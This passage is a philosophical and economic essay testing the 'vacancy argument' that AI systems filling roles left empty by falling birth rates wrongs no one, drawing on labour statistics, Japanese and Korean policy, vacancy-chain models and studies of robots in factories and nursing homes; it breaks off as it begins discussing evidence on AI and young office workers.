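# Filling vacated roles versus displacing people as a moral distinction in AI succession

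## The claim that AI takes only the places people have left empty

AI succession means AI systems taking humanity's place as the beings who do the work, hold the power and carry civilisation on. A successionist thinks this would be acceptable or good. The familiar worry about succession is displacement, in which machines take roles that people still hold, first from individual workers such as clerks and drivers and eventually from everyone. As birth rates fall, some writers, investors and governments say instead that there will soon be too few people to do the necessary work, and that AI will take only the roles left empty.

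If AI takes only the places people have left empty, that seems to matter morally. A worker whom a machine pushes out has grounds for complaint, but it is hard to say who is wronged when a machine takes a post that has been empty for years. Someone could then argue that AI might fill one empty place after another until no human held any, without wronging anyone. This reasoning, called the vacancy argument, draws a moral conclusion from demographic facts.

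### Fewer workers, then fewer people

The total fertility rate is the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. Ivanova (2024), in *Top labor economist says don't believe the AI doom narrative*, puts the rate that keeps a population steady at roughly 2.1, leaving migration aside. The margin above 2 makes up for children who die young and for the slight excess of boys among newborns. Below that rate, each generation is smaller than the one before. At 1.4, the children's generation is about two thirds the size of their parents', and the grandchildren's is less than half the size of their grandparents'.

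The shortfall usually reaches the workforce first, because people stop working some twenty years before they die. Suppose a country has 500,000 births a year, then a million a year during a three-decade baby boom, and then a fertility rate of 1.75. Mothers give birth at 30, everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, and nobody migrates. When the first boomers turn 65, a million people a year start to retire while only about 830,000 start work, so the workforce shrinks. The population is still growing, because about 690,000 people are born that year and only 500,000 die, all from the small generation born before the boom. Twenty years later the first boomers reach 85, deaths double, and the population falls too.

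In the years between, employers are short of staff while the country has more old people to look after than ever. Japan has already passed both turning points. According to Fortune (2026), its population fell in 2024 for the fourteenth year running, and projections show the country with almost 15 million fewer people of working age in twenty years' time.

### Who makes the claim

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, states the claim most fully in *The Handoff to Bots* (2025), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He starts by observing that every developed country except Israel has a fertility rate below replacement. He suspects that world population will begin to fall in about two decades, much earlier than officially projected, and he sees nothing that will stop the decline. Housing, child care and even payments of $75,000 per newborn have not reversed the fall in fertility.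 Unless something reverses the trend, he writes, the population will keep falling to zero. That last step simply extrapolates the current trend, and nobody knows what birth rates will be over that period.

Meanwhile, people are building AI agents and robots in enormous numbers. Kelly describes the two trends as a handoff from an economy of "the Born" to an economy of "the Made". The machines in this new economy both work and consume. Robots use most of the materials, AI agents do most of their thinking for other AI agents, and avatars make most media for other avatars. He wants machine consumers because an economy with a falling population loses customers as well as workers. People keep the activities where efficiency doesn't matter, such as art, exploration and sitting with the sick, and they remain the system's main beneficiaries. He thinks the task now is to "repopulate" the planet with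 enough capable and morally trained synthetic agents to take over the economy in time.

Kelly makes the moral claim only in his last paragraph. He writes that "we are replacing never-to-be-born humans with bots", and denies that bots are replacing existing humans or unborn ones. An unborn person will presumably exist one day and could find her place taken, but a never-to-be-born person will never exist, so the bot takes nothing from anyone. Kelly's claim depends heavily on this distinction, yet he gives it one sentence and does not defend it.

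In *The real AI boom hasn't even started yet*, an interview on Lenny's Podcast on 29 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2026) argued from the same demographic facts that AI and robots are arriving "precisely when we actually need them". He said that many countries will lose population over the next century, and that machines will have to do the jobs for which there are no people. Without AI, he said, "we'd be in a panic right now" about a shrinking economy. He also expects countries to admit fewer immigrants, which would make labour scarcer still, and he concludes that the remaining workers will be "at a premium, not at a discount".

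Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he is not a neutral party, but his argument can be judged on its merits. A shortage of workers raises wages only if nothing else can do their work. A machine that can fill a vacant nursing job can presumably also replace a nurse on the next ward, which puts the wage premium in doubt. The two halves of his claim are therefore consistent only if AI mostly fills vacant jobs, or if the growth it brings creates enough new work for people. He is counting on growth. He said mass job loss would require productivity growth of 10 to 50 per cent a year, far beyond anything on record. He allowed that this was possible, but said that prices would then collapse and a safety net would cost little. In that case, he is no longer claiming that people would keep their jobs.

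David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made the scarcity claim two years earlier and with more care. Autor (2024) argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that, barring a massive change in immigration policy, the United States and other rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". He called this a demographic fact, since everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive. Past births do limit how many 30-year-olds there will be, migration aside, but the number of jobs that need a human will depend on what machines can do by then and on what employers decide to do with them. Autor himself insists that such choices are open. He presents his main thesis, that AI could let workers without elite training make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors or lawyers, as a claim about what is attainable and "not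 a forecast".

The idea has become policy in East Asia. In *From Labor Scarcity to AI Society*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang (2026) find that governments there treat AI as a way to stretch scarce labour, while much of the American debate is about displacement. They add that labour is scarce partly because of political and legal limits on immigration.

The clearest example is Japan's AI robotics strategy, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), published by the Cabinet Secretariat. It cites a structural labour shortage caused by population decline, proposes robots to supplement the workforce, and sets a target of about ten million AI robots by 2040 across 18 fields, including elder care, farming, construction, policing and defence. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, promised to "vigorously promote" their adoption in all 18, according to BusinessToday's *Japan targets 10 million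 AI robots by 2040 under new national strategy* (2026). Journalists have added the moral interpretation. The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) describes robots as helping to "plug gaps in the workforce", and Fortune describes them as "not taking people's jobs, but filling the ones no one wants". However, a job no one wants differs from a job no one is there to do, because better pay might attract people to the unwanted job.

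Filling gaps is also only one of the Japanese government's reasons. The strategy's first goal is a share of more than 30 per cent of the world market, worth about 20 trillion yen in 2040. Japan's Cabinet Office argues in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) that labour shortages make Japan precisely the country that should adopt AI, but the same chapter acknowledges worries about employment and widening disparities. Those worries would be odd if AI only took empty places. The Cabinet Office also describes AI as changing from a tool that supports people's work into something that can make and carry out decisions for organisations and for society, whereas Autor compared it in 2024 with a calculator and a chainsaw.

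In South Korea, the two motives, global competition and a shortage of workers, belong to different ministries. The budget ministry announced 2.3 trillion won ($1.66 billion) for humanoid robots through 2030. *Korea to spend $1.66 bil. won through 2030 on full-stack humanoid development* (The Korea Times, 2026) presents the money as a response to global competition, with targets for domestic components and mass production. The health ministry's road map for care, which it took to the Cabinet in October 2026, responds to a projected shortage of care workers. *Korea plans round-the-clock AI eldercare from 2028* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the shortfall is expected to reach nearly a million in the coming decades. *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) puts it at 990,000 by 2043 and adds that 63 per cent of workers in long-term care facilities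 are in their sixties or older.

The road map includes both filling empty places and taking over work that people already do. At present a carer typically visits an old person at home once or twice a week, for an hour at most. Sensors, wearable devices and AI speakers would monitor the person in the hours between, when no carer has ever been there. This is an almost pure case of filling an empty place. The ministry is testing it in 400 households and expects to expand it from 2028, with mobile care robots to follow from 2030. In care facilities, however, staff now make rounds every two hours at night, and the plan is for motion sensors and "smart" diapers to alert them to problems. These devices would take over part of a job that people already do, though this may well be a relief to an ageing staff, most of whom report muscle or joint pain.

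### A modest claim and a larger one

People can move from a modest claim to a succession claim without noticing. The modest claim is that AI can keep services running for a smaller population. The work still serves people, and they continue to decide what gets done. The succession claim is that AI may replace humanity altogether, as long as it takes only the places people have left empty.

Autor, Andreessen and the two governments make only the modest claim. Autor would plainly reject the larger one. Ivanova quotes him as calling a future in which human labour has no economic value "an ungovernable nightmare". Andreessen argues for a growing economy with well-paid people in it. The South Korean health ministry wants human caregivers to stay at the centre of services that need a personal touch, and the Japanese plan's stated ideal is a society in which humans and AI collaborate.

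In The Technium, Kelly has machines take over the productive economy and most of its consumption, which is a good part of what succession means. But he keeps all of it "in service of our own definition of progress", so he is not fully a successionist. He also thinks the human population will fall towards zero unless something stops it, and an economy whose purpose is to serve the remaining humans has no purpose once none remain. He does not discuss what would justify the machines' economy after that.

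None of these people argues that empty places would make a complete replacement of humanity acceptable. Others defend that conclusion, including the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues for replacement by artificial beings, and Matthew Barnett, who defends a peaceful disempowerment of humans. The modest claim is tied to theirs because it has no obvious limit. If the lack of anyone to do the job is a reason for a machine to lift patients in a care home, it is equally a reason for a machine to sit on the council in a village that has run out of candidates. Policing and defence are already on the Japanese list. Someone who accepts the reason in the care home but rejects it in the council chamber needs to explain the difference.

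### Wronging, harming and bad outcomes

The vacancy argument is about wronging people, which is often confused with harming them and with bad outcomes. To wrong someone is to treat that particular person in a way that gives them a justified complaint. A friend who secretly reads your diary wrongs you, even if you never find out and nothing comes of it. To harm someone is to make them worse off, which can happen without wronging them. A baker who opens a better shop across the road may take half the old baker's customers, but the old baker has no justified complaint. A bad outcome is a state of affairs that is worse than it might have been, whether or not anyone caused it, as when a late frost kills the blossom in an orchard.

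The two bakers show why the argument has to be about whether AI wrongs people, since a lot of acceptable conduct harms somebody. A defender of gap-filling AI can therefore admit that some people end up worse off, as long as none of them has a justified complaint.

According to the person-affecting view, an act is wrong, or an outcome bad, only if it is so for some particular person. Someone who holds this view sees nothing to regret in a smaller population unless it is worse for someone. Opponents of the view believe in impersonal value, meaning that an outcome can be better or worse even if it is not better or worse for any particular person.

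### The vacancy argument in six premises

Nobody mentioned so far sets out the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction from several sources, with the missing steps added.

1. Vacancy premise: the role is empty and no living person is available to take it. For this to hold, "available" has to mean more than "willing to do it at the pay and conditions on offer".
2. Independence premise: neither the AI nor those who deploy it caused the role to be empty. This requires that low birth rates and missing applicants have a history in which AI and the firms and governments behind it played no part.
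3. No-injury premise: filling an empty role gives no living person a justified complaint. It fails if people have a claim to something that an empty role gives them, such as bargaining power or the chance to take the role later.
4. Never-born premise: the people who would have held the role will never exist, so they cannot be wronged. Here it must be true that only someone who exists at some time can have a complaint, and also that these people were never going to exist whatever anyone did about AI.
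5. No-victim premise: an act that wrongs no one is not wrong. This depends on the person-affecting view of wrongness, and it falls if destroying something of impersonal value can be wrong.
6. Composition premise: what holds for each role filled holds for all of them together. For that, the millionth role that AI fills must leave people in the same moral position as the first did.

Conclusion: if AI systems came to hold every role in this way, so that AI succession was complete, nobody would have done anything wrong.

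The first premise generalises what Autor, Andreessen and the two governments say about worker shortages. Andreessen also suggests the second when he says that the timing has worked out "miraculously well", which implies a coincidence. Kelly, by contrast, thinks it "no coincidence" that people should stop having children just as they invent artificial minds, but he doesn't explain the connection. The third premise is a natural reading of the remark about robots and jobs no one wants, and the fourth is Kelly's own. None of them supplies the fifth or sixth, which a successionist would have to add to extend the argument from a care home in a shrinking town to the whole of civilisation.

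The first two premises serve mainly to make the third and fourth believable, and add little to the final step. Filling a vacancy doesn't rule out a complaint, since a landlord who hounds a tenant out and then lets the flat has filled a vacancy, and the old tenant can still complain. The third and fourth premises are supposed to cover everyone who might complain, but they leave out people who will be born later. A girl born in 2040 is neither a living person now nor never-to-be-born. She will grow up in a country where machines hold posts that were empty before she was born, and she may want one of them. Kelly's term "the unborn" includes her, but he merely denies that bots are replacing such people. To close the gap, "living person" in the third premise has to mean anyone who is alive at any time while the AI holds the role. That makes the premise much harder to satisfy, because someone may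 want the role twenty years after a machine takes it, even if it was empty at the time.

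## What it means for a role to be vacant

The vacancy premise is that the role is empty and that no living person is available to take it. Calling a role "vacant" conflates these two conditions, and the word can describe at least four different situations.

In a hypothetical small Japanese town, four roles have no person filling them. The care home has advertised a night shift for a year without receiving an application. A town hall clerk has just retired, and a school-leaver would like her job. A café has opened with a robot arm behind the counter, because the owner expected no one to apply and never created a job for a barista. The temple has had no priest since the last one died, and nobody now visits the bereaved. Only the care home has looked for someone and failed. The clerk's job has a willing candidate, and nobody has found out whether the café or the temple could have had one.

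Cafés like this exist in South Korea. According to the South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026), a company called Lounge X runs eight coffee shops with no staff, and its chief executive says the number of baristas in their early twenties is "drastically declining". But the company also employs baristas at four other shops, so it can evidently find some. Owners of unstaffed shops also mention rising wage costs, so they could presumably hire baristas but find them too expensive. Since the jobs at the unstaffed shops never existed, nobody can say how many people would have applied for them.

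The priest's role is harder to judge. Many such roles, like that of the neighbour who notices that an old man's curtains are still drawn at noon, were never paid jobs, and they tend to disappear along with the community around them. In *Service Shortages to Dent Japan FY '40 GDP by 76 T. Yen* (2025), Jiji Press reported that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had warned that if care, medicine and shops withdraw from depopulated areas, living conditions there will worsen and more people may leave. But those who leave are still alive, and some of them would have been the missing neighbours. It is also unclear whether a machine can fill such a role at all. Part of what a mourner wants from a priest may be that another person has come. If so, the machine provides a different service and the priest's role stays vacant.

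### What officials count as a vacancy

Official statistics define a vacancy more narrowly. Eurostat's *Glossary: Job vacancy rate (JVR)* (2021) defines a job vacancy as a paid post that is newly created, unoccupied or about to become vacant. The employer must be taking active steps to find a suitable candidate from outside the enterprise, be prepared to take further steps, and intend to fill the post immediately or within a specific period. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job as open on the last business day of the month if there is work for a specific position, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside.

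Both definitions depend on what the employer is doing, not on how many people could take the job. The clerk's post counts as a vacancy once the town hall advertises it, even if fifty people apply that afternoon. The barista's job and the neighbour's never count.

Eurostat's measure would count the care home's night shift as vacant only while the manager keeps trying to fill it. The vacancy rate is the number of vacancies divided by all posts, occupied and vacant, times 100. A home with 45 staff and five advertised posts has a rate of 10 per cent. If the manager gives up on the five posts and buys motion sensors, the rate drops to zero, though the same 45 people work there. A falling vacancy rate can therefore mean that employers have found people or that they have stopped looking. Official figures are poor evidence for the vacancy premise because they include jobs that someone will take next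 week and leave out those that employers have given up on filling.

### A shortage at what wage?

The care home has at least tried to hire for its night shift, so the shift looks like a strong candidate for a role nobody is available to take, but whether anyone is available may depend on what it pays. In *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1958) described a labour shortage as a situation in which firms want more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. A night shift that attracts nobody at 1,300 yen an hour might attract several people at 2,000, or at 1,300 with a second carer on duty.

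A shortage can last for years because pay is too low, even if employers are raising it and there is no real lack of people. Arrow wanted to explain why American firms had been short of engineers and scientists for much of the period since the war, when the market should have corrected itself. His answer was that wages rise in a shortage, but slowly, and they never catch up if demand keeps growing.

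With a single type of worker, the model is simple. Let *X* be the shortage, meaning the number of jobs on offer minus the number of people willing to take them at current pay. Pay rises by *k* per cent a year for each unfilled job. Each 1 per cent rise in pay shrinks the shortage by *s* jobs, partly because more people apply and partly because employers want fewer of them. Meanwhile, growing demand adds *e* jobs a year to the shortage. The shortage then changes at the rate *e* − *skX*, and it settles at

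*X* = *e* / (*sk*).

Suppose demand for carers grows by 10,000 jobs a year, each 1 per cent pay rise closes a gap of 5,000 jobs, and pay goes up by 1 per cent a year for every 10,000 unfilled jobs. The shortage settles at 20,000, where pay rises by 2 per cent a year, just enough to offset the growth in demand. If employers raised pay twice as fast for the same number of unfilled jobs, the shortage would settle at 10,000. A shrinking supply of workers has the same effect as growing demand, since only the difference between the two matters. The shortage can last indefinitely, even though a high enough wage would end it at any time.

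This doesn't refute the vacancy premise, because a market can clear while people's needs go unmet. A carer who comes for better pay may leave a supermarket short of staff. If the supermarket raises its pay too, some employer eventually finds labour too expensive and withdraws a job. If that job was helping an old man at night, he goes without help, even though the economist can report that there is no shortage. A defender of the premise could fairly say that his unmet need is the vacancy that matters.

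It is more useful to call a person "available" for a role if she would take it on terms reasonable to offer her, without leaving more important work undone. But economics alone can't settle which terms are reasonable or which work is more important, so two people who agree on every wage and birth rate could still disagree about whether the night shift is vacant.

### How many empty places will Japan have?

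The same difficulty affects whole countries. In the central version of Japan's official population projection (Iwasawa, Beppu and colleagues, 2023, *日本の将来推計人口（令和5年推計）について*), the number of people aged 15 to 64 falls from 75.09 million in 2020 to 45.35 million in 2070, and the total population falls from 126.15 million to 87 million. Suppose there was one post for each person of working age in 2020. This is crude, since some people of that age don't work and some older people do, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

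Japan would have 29.7 million empty posts in 2070 if it kept every post it had in 2020. But 87 million people need fewer hairdressers than 126 million did, so it might instead keep the same number of posts per resident. People of working age made up 59.5 per cent of the population in 2020, and the same share of 87 million is 51.8 million, which would leave 6.4 million posts empty. If work changed only in proportion to the number of people aged 65 or over, as some care work roughly does, 24.8 million posts would be empty. If pay rose until every remaining post had a taker, there would be no empty posts.

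The table shows the same calculation for versions of the projection with higher and lower birth rates, in millions of empty places in 2070.

| What Japan keeps | Central births | High births | Low births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post of 2020 | 29.7 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| Posts per person aged 65 or over | 24.8 | 19.5 | 29.3 |
| Posts per resident | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Only posts that fill once pay has risen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

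The choice of what to keep can change the answer by 30 million, while going from high to low births changes it by at most 10 million. The supply of people is also partly a choice, because it depends on immigration. The projection assumes net immigration of about 164,000 foreigners a year until 2040, but Iwasawa and colleagues find that with 500,000 or more a year, the population would still exceed 100 million in 2070.

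The number of empty posts therefore depends on a baseline that someone has to choose. Birth rates show how many people there will be, but not how many posts there ought to be. Keeping the number of posts per resident constant is easy to defend, because it preserves what each person receives. The other 23 million posts exist only if Japan's economy is to stay as large as it was when the country had 39 million more people. Someone has to want an economy of that size and say whom the extra work is for. In Kelly's picture the machines are consumers too, so demand for work need not fall with the population, and the number of "empty" posts has no upper limit.

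### One retirement, several moves

People move between roles, so the school-leaver would probably not step straight into the retired clerk's job. More likely someone from the town library gets the job, the school secretary moves to the library, and the school-leaver becomes the school secretary. The sociologist Harrison White called such a sequence a vacancy chain. Each person who moves up leaves a vacancy lower down, and the chain ends when a newcomer takes the last post or the employer leaves it empty.

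Such chains are common. Elsby, Michaels and colleagues estimate in *Vacancy Chains* (2022) that about 45 per cent of hires in the United States replace someone who has quit. In their model of the country's labour market, each new position leads to about two hires on average. If every hire has the same chance *q* of opening another post that an employer fills, the expected number of hires is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). An average of two therefore means that about half of all hires lead to another.

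Retirements can also start vacancy chains. Blum and colleagues (1997) note in *Vacancy Chains and Equilibration in Senior-Level Labor-Markets* that senior posts typically open when someone retires or an employer creates a new position, and that filling one often opens another elsewhere. According to Murray's *Reallocation and Retirements*, the length of the chain depends on how often firms replace retirees, how often they hire those replacements from other firms, and how often those firms replace the people they lost.

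If a machine takes the retired clerk's job, the librarian stays at the library, the secretary stays at the school, and the school-leaver has no job. If the machine takes the job in the school office instead, the two older workers move up as before, but the school-leaver still has no job. Wherever the machine enters the chain, the school-leaver is the one left without work, and may never have applied for the post the machine took or even known it existed. An employer can therefore truthfully say that the post was empty and nobody wanted it, even though the machine has left someone without a job.

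An important exception arises when more people retire than start work, because some chains then end in a post that nobody takes. In the earlier example of a country after its baby boom, a million people a year retired and about 830,000 started work. If employers want to keep every post, about 170,000 chains a year end without a newcomer. Up to that many machines could then enter each year without keeping any young person out. This case gives the vacancy premise its strongest support.

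The limit applies to the country as a whole, however, and no single employer can tell whether its own machine falls within it. The limit also depends on how many posts the country needs, since with fewer posts, fewer chains end in a gap. The gap appears at the end of the chain, in a job that people leave and nobody moves into, which is probably the night shift at the care home. The clerk's retirement from the town hall therefore does not show that the town hall is short of people.

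### When the employer stops hiring

An employer can also end a chain deliberately through attrition, which means cutting a workforce by not replacing people who leave, so that nobody is dismissed. In the model by Elsby and colleagues, less productive firms go through a phase called "natural wastage", in which they neither hire nor fire and shrink as people quit.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 clerks, 5 per cent of them leave each year, and software takes over the work of those who leave. After ten years the bank has about 600 clerks and has dismissed no one. The software hasn't displaced any clerks, because each of the roughly 400 jobs it took over was already empty. But young people may have wanted those jobs all along, in which case the vacancy premise is false for those jobs.

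The care home stopped hiring because nobody applied, while the bank stopped because it no longer wanted anyone. Neither is recruiting, so both have a vacancy rate of zero, and vacancy statistics don't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, one would have to know who would have applied if the employer had kept looking.

Attrition is especially likely to matter in Japan. The OECD suggests in *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* that AI may cost fewer people their jobs there than elsewhere because of Japan's chronic labour shortages and long-term employment practices. Those practices protect people who already have a job much more than people who have yet to find one.

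### Too few workers and too many clerks

Forecasters disagree about how short of workers Japan will be in 2040. The Recruit Works Institute, a Japanese research body, expects a shortage of 11 million workers if the economy barely grows, and says faster growth would make it worse. *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), the revised employment projection from Japan's economy ministry, METI, assumes much faster growth and shows no large overall shortage. In this projection, the number of people in work falls from 67.06 million in 2022 to 63.03 million in 2040, but AI, robots and better-trained workers save the labour of about two million people. The projection assumes that the ministry meets its own investment targets, so it is partly a plan.

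Within that total, occupations differ widely. By 2040 METI expects Japan to have a shortage of 2.6 million frontline workers, mostly in factories, and a surplus of 4.37 million clerical workers. It also expects a shortage of 3.39 million engineers and technicians who put AI and robots to use. These estimates are uncertain. According to Xinhua's *Japan projects shortage of 3.26m workers in AI, robotics by 2040* (2025), the first edition projected nearly the same shortage in AI and robotics but put demand for these workers at 4.98 million. A year later the ministry raised its demand estimate to 7.82 million and its supply estimate by almost as much.

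The clerical surplus is especially awkward for the vacancy premise because AI produces it, and nothing about the technology makes it stop once a shortage is filled. METI estimates that Japan would need 15.3 million clerical workers in 2040 without generative AI and similar technology, and it expects 14.76 million people to be available for such work, a shortage of about half a million. With AI, the ministry's main projection is that Japan would need only 10.4 million. If AI advances faster, it would need 6.8 million, leaving about eight million people without clerical jobs.

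Most of this could happen through attrition. Japan had 14.55 million clerical workers in 2022. If their ages are spread evenly over a 45-year career, about 5.8 million of them will reach 65 by 2040. Employers could then reduce the workforce to 10.4 million without dismissing anyone, and would still need to hire about 1.7 million people. But METI's supply figure implies that about six million newcomers would be looking for those 1.7 million jobs. METI estimates supply largely from past trends, so some of them would presumably go into other occupations. Even so, each clerical post would be empty when AI took over its work, and millions of people would be available to do it.

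AI also reduces the need for workers least in the jobs where a shortage would be hardest to bear. In METI's main projection, it reduces the need for clerical workers by about a third, but the need for health-care support staff and similar workers only from 620,000 to 610,000. The ministry thinks AI will mostly help people in jobs built on human contact work better and will seldom replace them.

The shortages and surpluses are also in different places. METI expects greater Tokyo to have 1.93 million more workers than jobs, most of them clerical, while five of the other eight regions run short. The person who could have taken the night shift at the care home may therefore be looking for office work in Tokyo. Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang describe a similar mismatch across East Asia between the work people train for, the work they want and the work that still needs doing. The job seeker in Tokyo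 may have good reasons not to move or retrain. If she would refuse any reasonable offer, she is not available, and the night shift is vacant in the sense the premise requires. The office job is not vacant in that sense, because she wants it, even if its last holder retired before the software arrived.

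## Evidence on whether machines fill gaps or push people out

An employer could use machines only for jobs that nobody will take on reasonable terms, like the night shift, and leave the office job to the woman in Tokyo who wants it. Economists have studied robots in factories and nursing homes long enough to partly answer whether employers do this, though nearly all of those robots predate current AI. The evidence on AI itself is newer and mostly concerns young office workers.

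### Ageing countries buy more robots

If machines fill gaps, they should spread fastest where workers are becoming scarce. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested this by comparing how much countries aged between 1993 and 2014 with how many industrial robots they added per thousand workers. They measured ageing as the rise in the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explains about 35 per cent of the variation in robot growth between countries. A country where the ratio rose by 10 percentage points more added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, and the average increase was three. By 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, while Germany had 17.1 and South Korea 19.7.

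Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the pattern through wages. Manual production work falls mainly to young and middle-aged people, and employers have to pay them more as their numbers shrink. In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when

*W* / *A* > *P*,

where *W* is the worker's wage, *A* is the worker's productivity relative to the machine's, and *P* is the cost of renting the machine. Suppose a machine does as much as one worker and costs 2,000 yen an hour. An employer who pays workers 1,800 yen keeps them, but one who has to pay 2,200 yen rents the machine.

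This is good evidence that scarcity drives automation, but it is weaker evidence for the vacancy premise than it looks. The model has no vacancies, because wages adjust until every firm can hire as many workers as it wants at the going rate. Firms in the model automate because workers have become expensive, so machines take tasks that people would do for a high enough wage. The employer in the example could have hired a person for 2,200 yen.

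Robots might also attract or repel migrants and so change a country's age structure, which would reverse cause and effect. To deal with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, long before most of the robots arrived, and got similar results. They found no link between ageing and technologies that don't replace manual workers, such as computers, which makes it less likely that ageing countries simply buy more of every technology.

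However, the timing of robot adoption fits poorly with the premise that machines fill vacated jobs. Current and future ageing predicts adoption, but past ageing does not, so firms apparently install robots before all the workers have left. An employer who expects a shortage in 2035 may buy a machine in 2026, and the machine may spend those nine years doing a job that somebody wanted.

Machines developed in countries that are short of workers are also used elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing countries develop more automation technology and export it to the rest of the world. Germany and Japan each have six major robot manufacturers, while the United States has one. According to MIT News, robots in Germany have mostly made up for absent workers, but relatively more robots in the United States have displaced people. A robot that a German firm developed because it could not find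 welders may therefore displace a welder in Ohio.

### More robots and more jobs in Japan

Japan has used industrial robots on a large scale for longer than any other big economy, and its experience differs from the American one. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) studied robot sales there from 1978 to 2017, using the fact that some types of robot fell in price faster than others. Welding robots became much cheaper, which helped vehicle makers. Electronics firms mostly used assembly robots, whose price fell less. Comparing such industries gives a rough experiment because a firm's need for workers barely affects the price of welding robots.

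When robots became 1 per cent cheaper for an industry, it used 1.54 per cent more of them and employed 0.44 per cent more people. Lower costs let firms cut prices and sell more, and the extra production created more work for people than the robots took away. Employment rose among workers under 35 and those over 50.

Adachi and colleagues also looked at local labour markets to compare Japan with the United States. One additional robot per thousand workers raised local employment by about 1.9 per cent in Japan. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States is a fall of about 1.7 per cent. In Japan, average hours per worker fell by about 1.9 per cent and hourly wages rose by 4 per cent. The figures for employment and hours imply that the total amount of human work hardly changed but was shared among more people.

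This is hard to describe as either filling gaps or pushing people out. Japan's working-age population was still growing until the mid-1990s, which means many of these robots arrived when the country had no demographic gap to fill. Firms bought them because they were cheap, and most workers seem to have benefited. But the local population grew almost as fast as local employment, so the share of residents with jobs did not detectably change. Some of the new workers had probably moved from elsewhere, perhaps leaving a gap there. The industry-level estimates also rest on only 13 industries, a small number for a conclusion about a national economy.

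A shrinking workforce doesn't guarantee that machines will only fill gaps, either. Adachi and colleagues cite research finding that in Germany, which is also ageing fast, robots reduced employment in manufacturing and increased it in services. Workers can lose out even if total employment holds up, because a 55-year-old machinist can't necessarily become a nurse.

### When the law creates the shortage

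At the end of 1964 the United States closed the Bracero programme, under which Mexican labourers worked temporarily on American farms. The closure was close to an experiment on what employers do when they lose workers. The government expected farms to hire more Americans and pay them more. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) measured how exposed each state was to the exclusion of almost half a million braceros. If the policy had worked, farm wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers.

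Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on farm wages or employment, and they could rule out the wage increase that standard theory predicts when technology stays the same. Growers had adopted methods that needed less labour and switched to different crops. The policy may have had an effect too small to detect, but it fell short of what its supporters had promised.

The farms weren't short of people in the sense the vacancy premise requires, although this looks like gap-filling because the machines came after the workers left. Several hundred thousand willing men were a short journey away. They had been doing the work and would presumably have continued if the law had let them. The same may be true of care work in countries that admit few foreign carers.

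The case also shows that flat wages aren't proof that an employer had plenty of workers to choose from. Economists often look for rising pay as a sign that workers are scarce, but when workers suddenly became scarce on American farms, pay hardly moved because growers could reduce their need for labour instead. In terms of Arrow's model, employers closed the gap by offering fewer jobs.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

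Nursing homes are a better test of the vacancy premise than farms or car factories, because the demand for care rises as the supply of carers falls. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. About a quarter had at least one robot. The most common kind monitored residents and alerted staff when someone had left their bed or fallen. Others helped carers lift people.

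A nursing home may buy robots because it can't find staff, so a simple comparison of homes with and without robots could mislead. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others, but their labour markets did not appear to differ much. If homes in the more generous prefectures ended up with different staffing, robots were a likely reason.

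By this method, homes that adopted robots had about 28 per cent more care workers, 39 per cent more nurses and 26 per cent more staff overall. They were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. The whole increase came from non-regular employees, who have part-time or temporary contracts and fewer benefits. The estimates for regular employees were slightly negative, but too imprecise to show a fall.

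The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain. The simple comparison gives a difference of only 3 to 8 per cent, so most of the effect depends on the subsidies being a fair experiment. The survey also counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would report more staff even if residents received no more care. Something similar happened in Japanese factories, where more people worked fewer hours each.

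Later evidence points the same way. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed homes over time and found that those adopting robots gained staff and kept them longer. Carers spent more of their effort on "human touch" tasks. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. These are associations, and well-run homes may be quicker to buy robots, but the study shows little sign of machines pushing carers out.

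These findings are good news about care robots, but they do not quite support the vacancy premise. If nobody had been available for these jobs, robots should have done the missing work while the number of staff stayed the same. Instead, more people came or stayed. Some of the shortage evidently resulted from working conditions. In a Japanese government survey, about one in seven people who had left care work gave back pain as a reason. Pay was also low. Eggleston and colleagues put care workers' average pay in 2017 at 965 yen an hour, only 7 per cent above the average minimum wage of 902 yen.

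A manager can't easily fix this alone, because the government sets the fees that nursing homes charge. A home may therefore be unable to fill the night shift at any wage it can afford, even though people would take the job at a wage the country could afford. Whether the post is vacant depends on which of those wages we use as the test, and we can't settle that by surveying nursing homes.

### Fewer openings for young office workers

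The best-known evidence on AI comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

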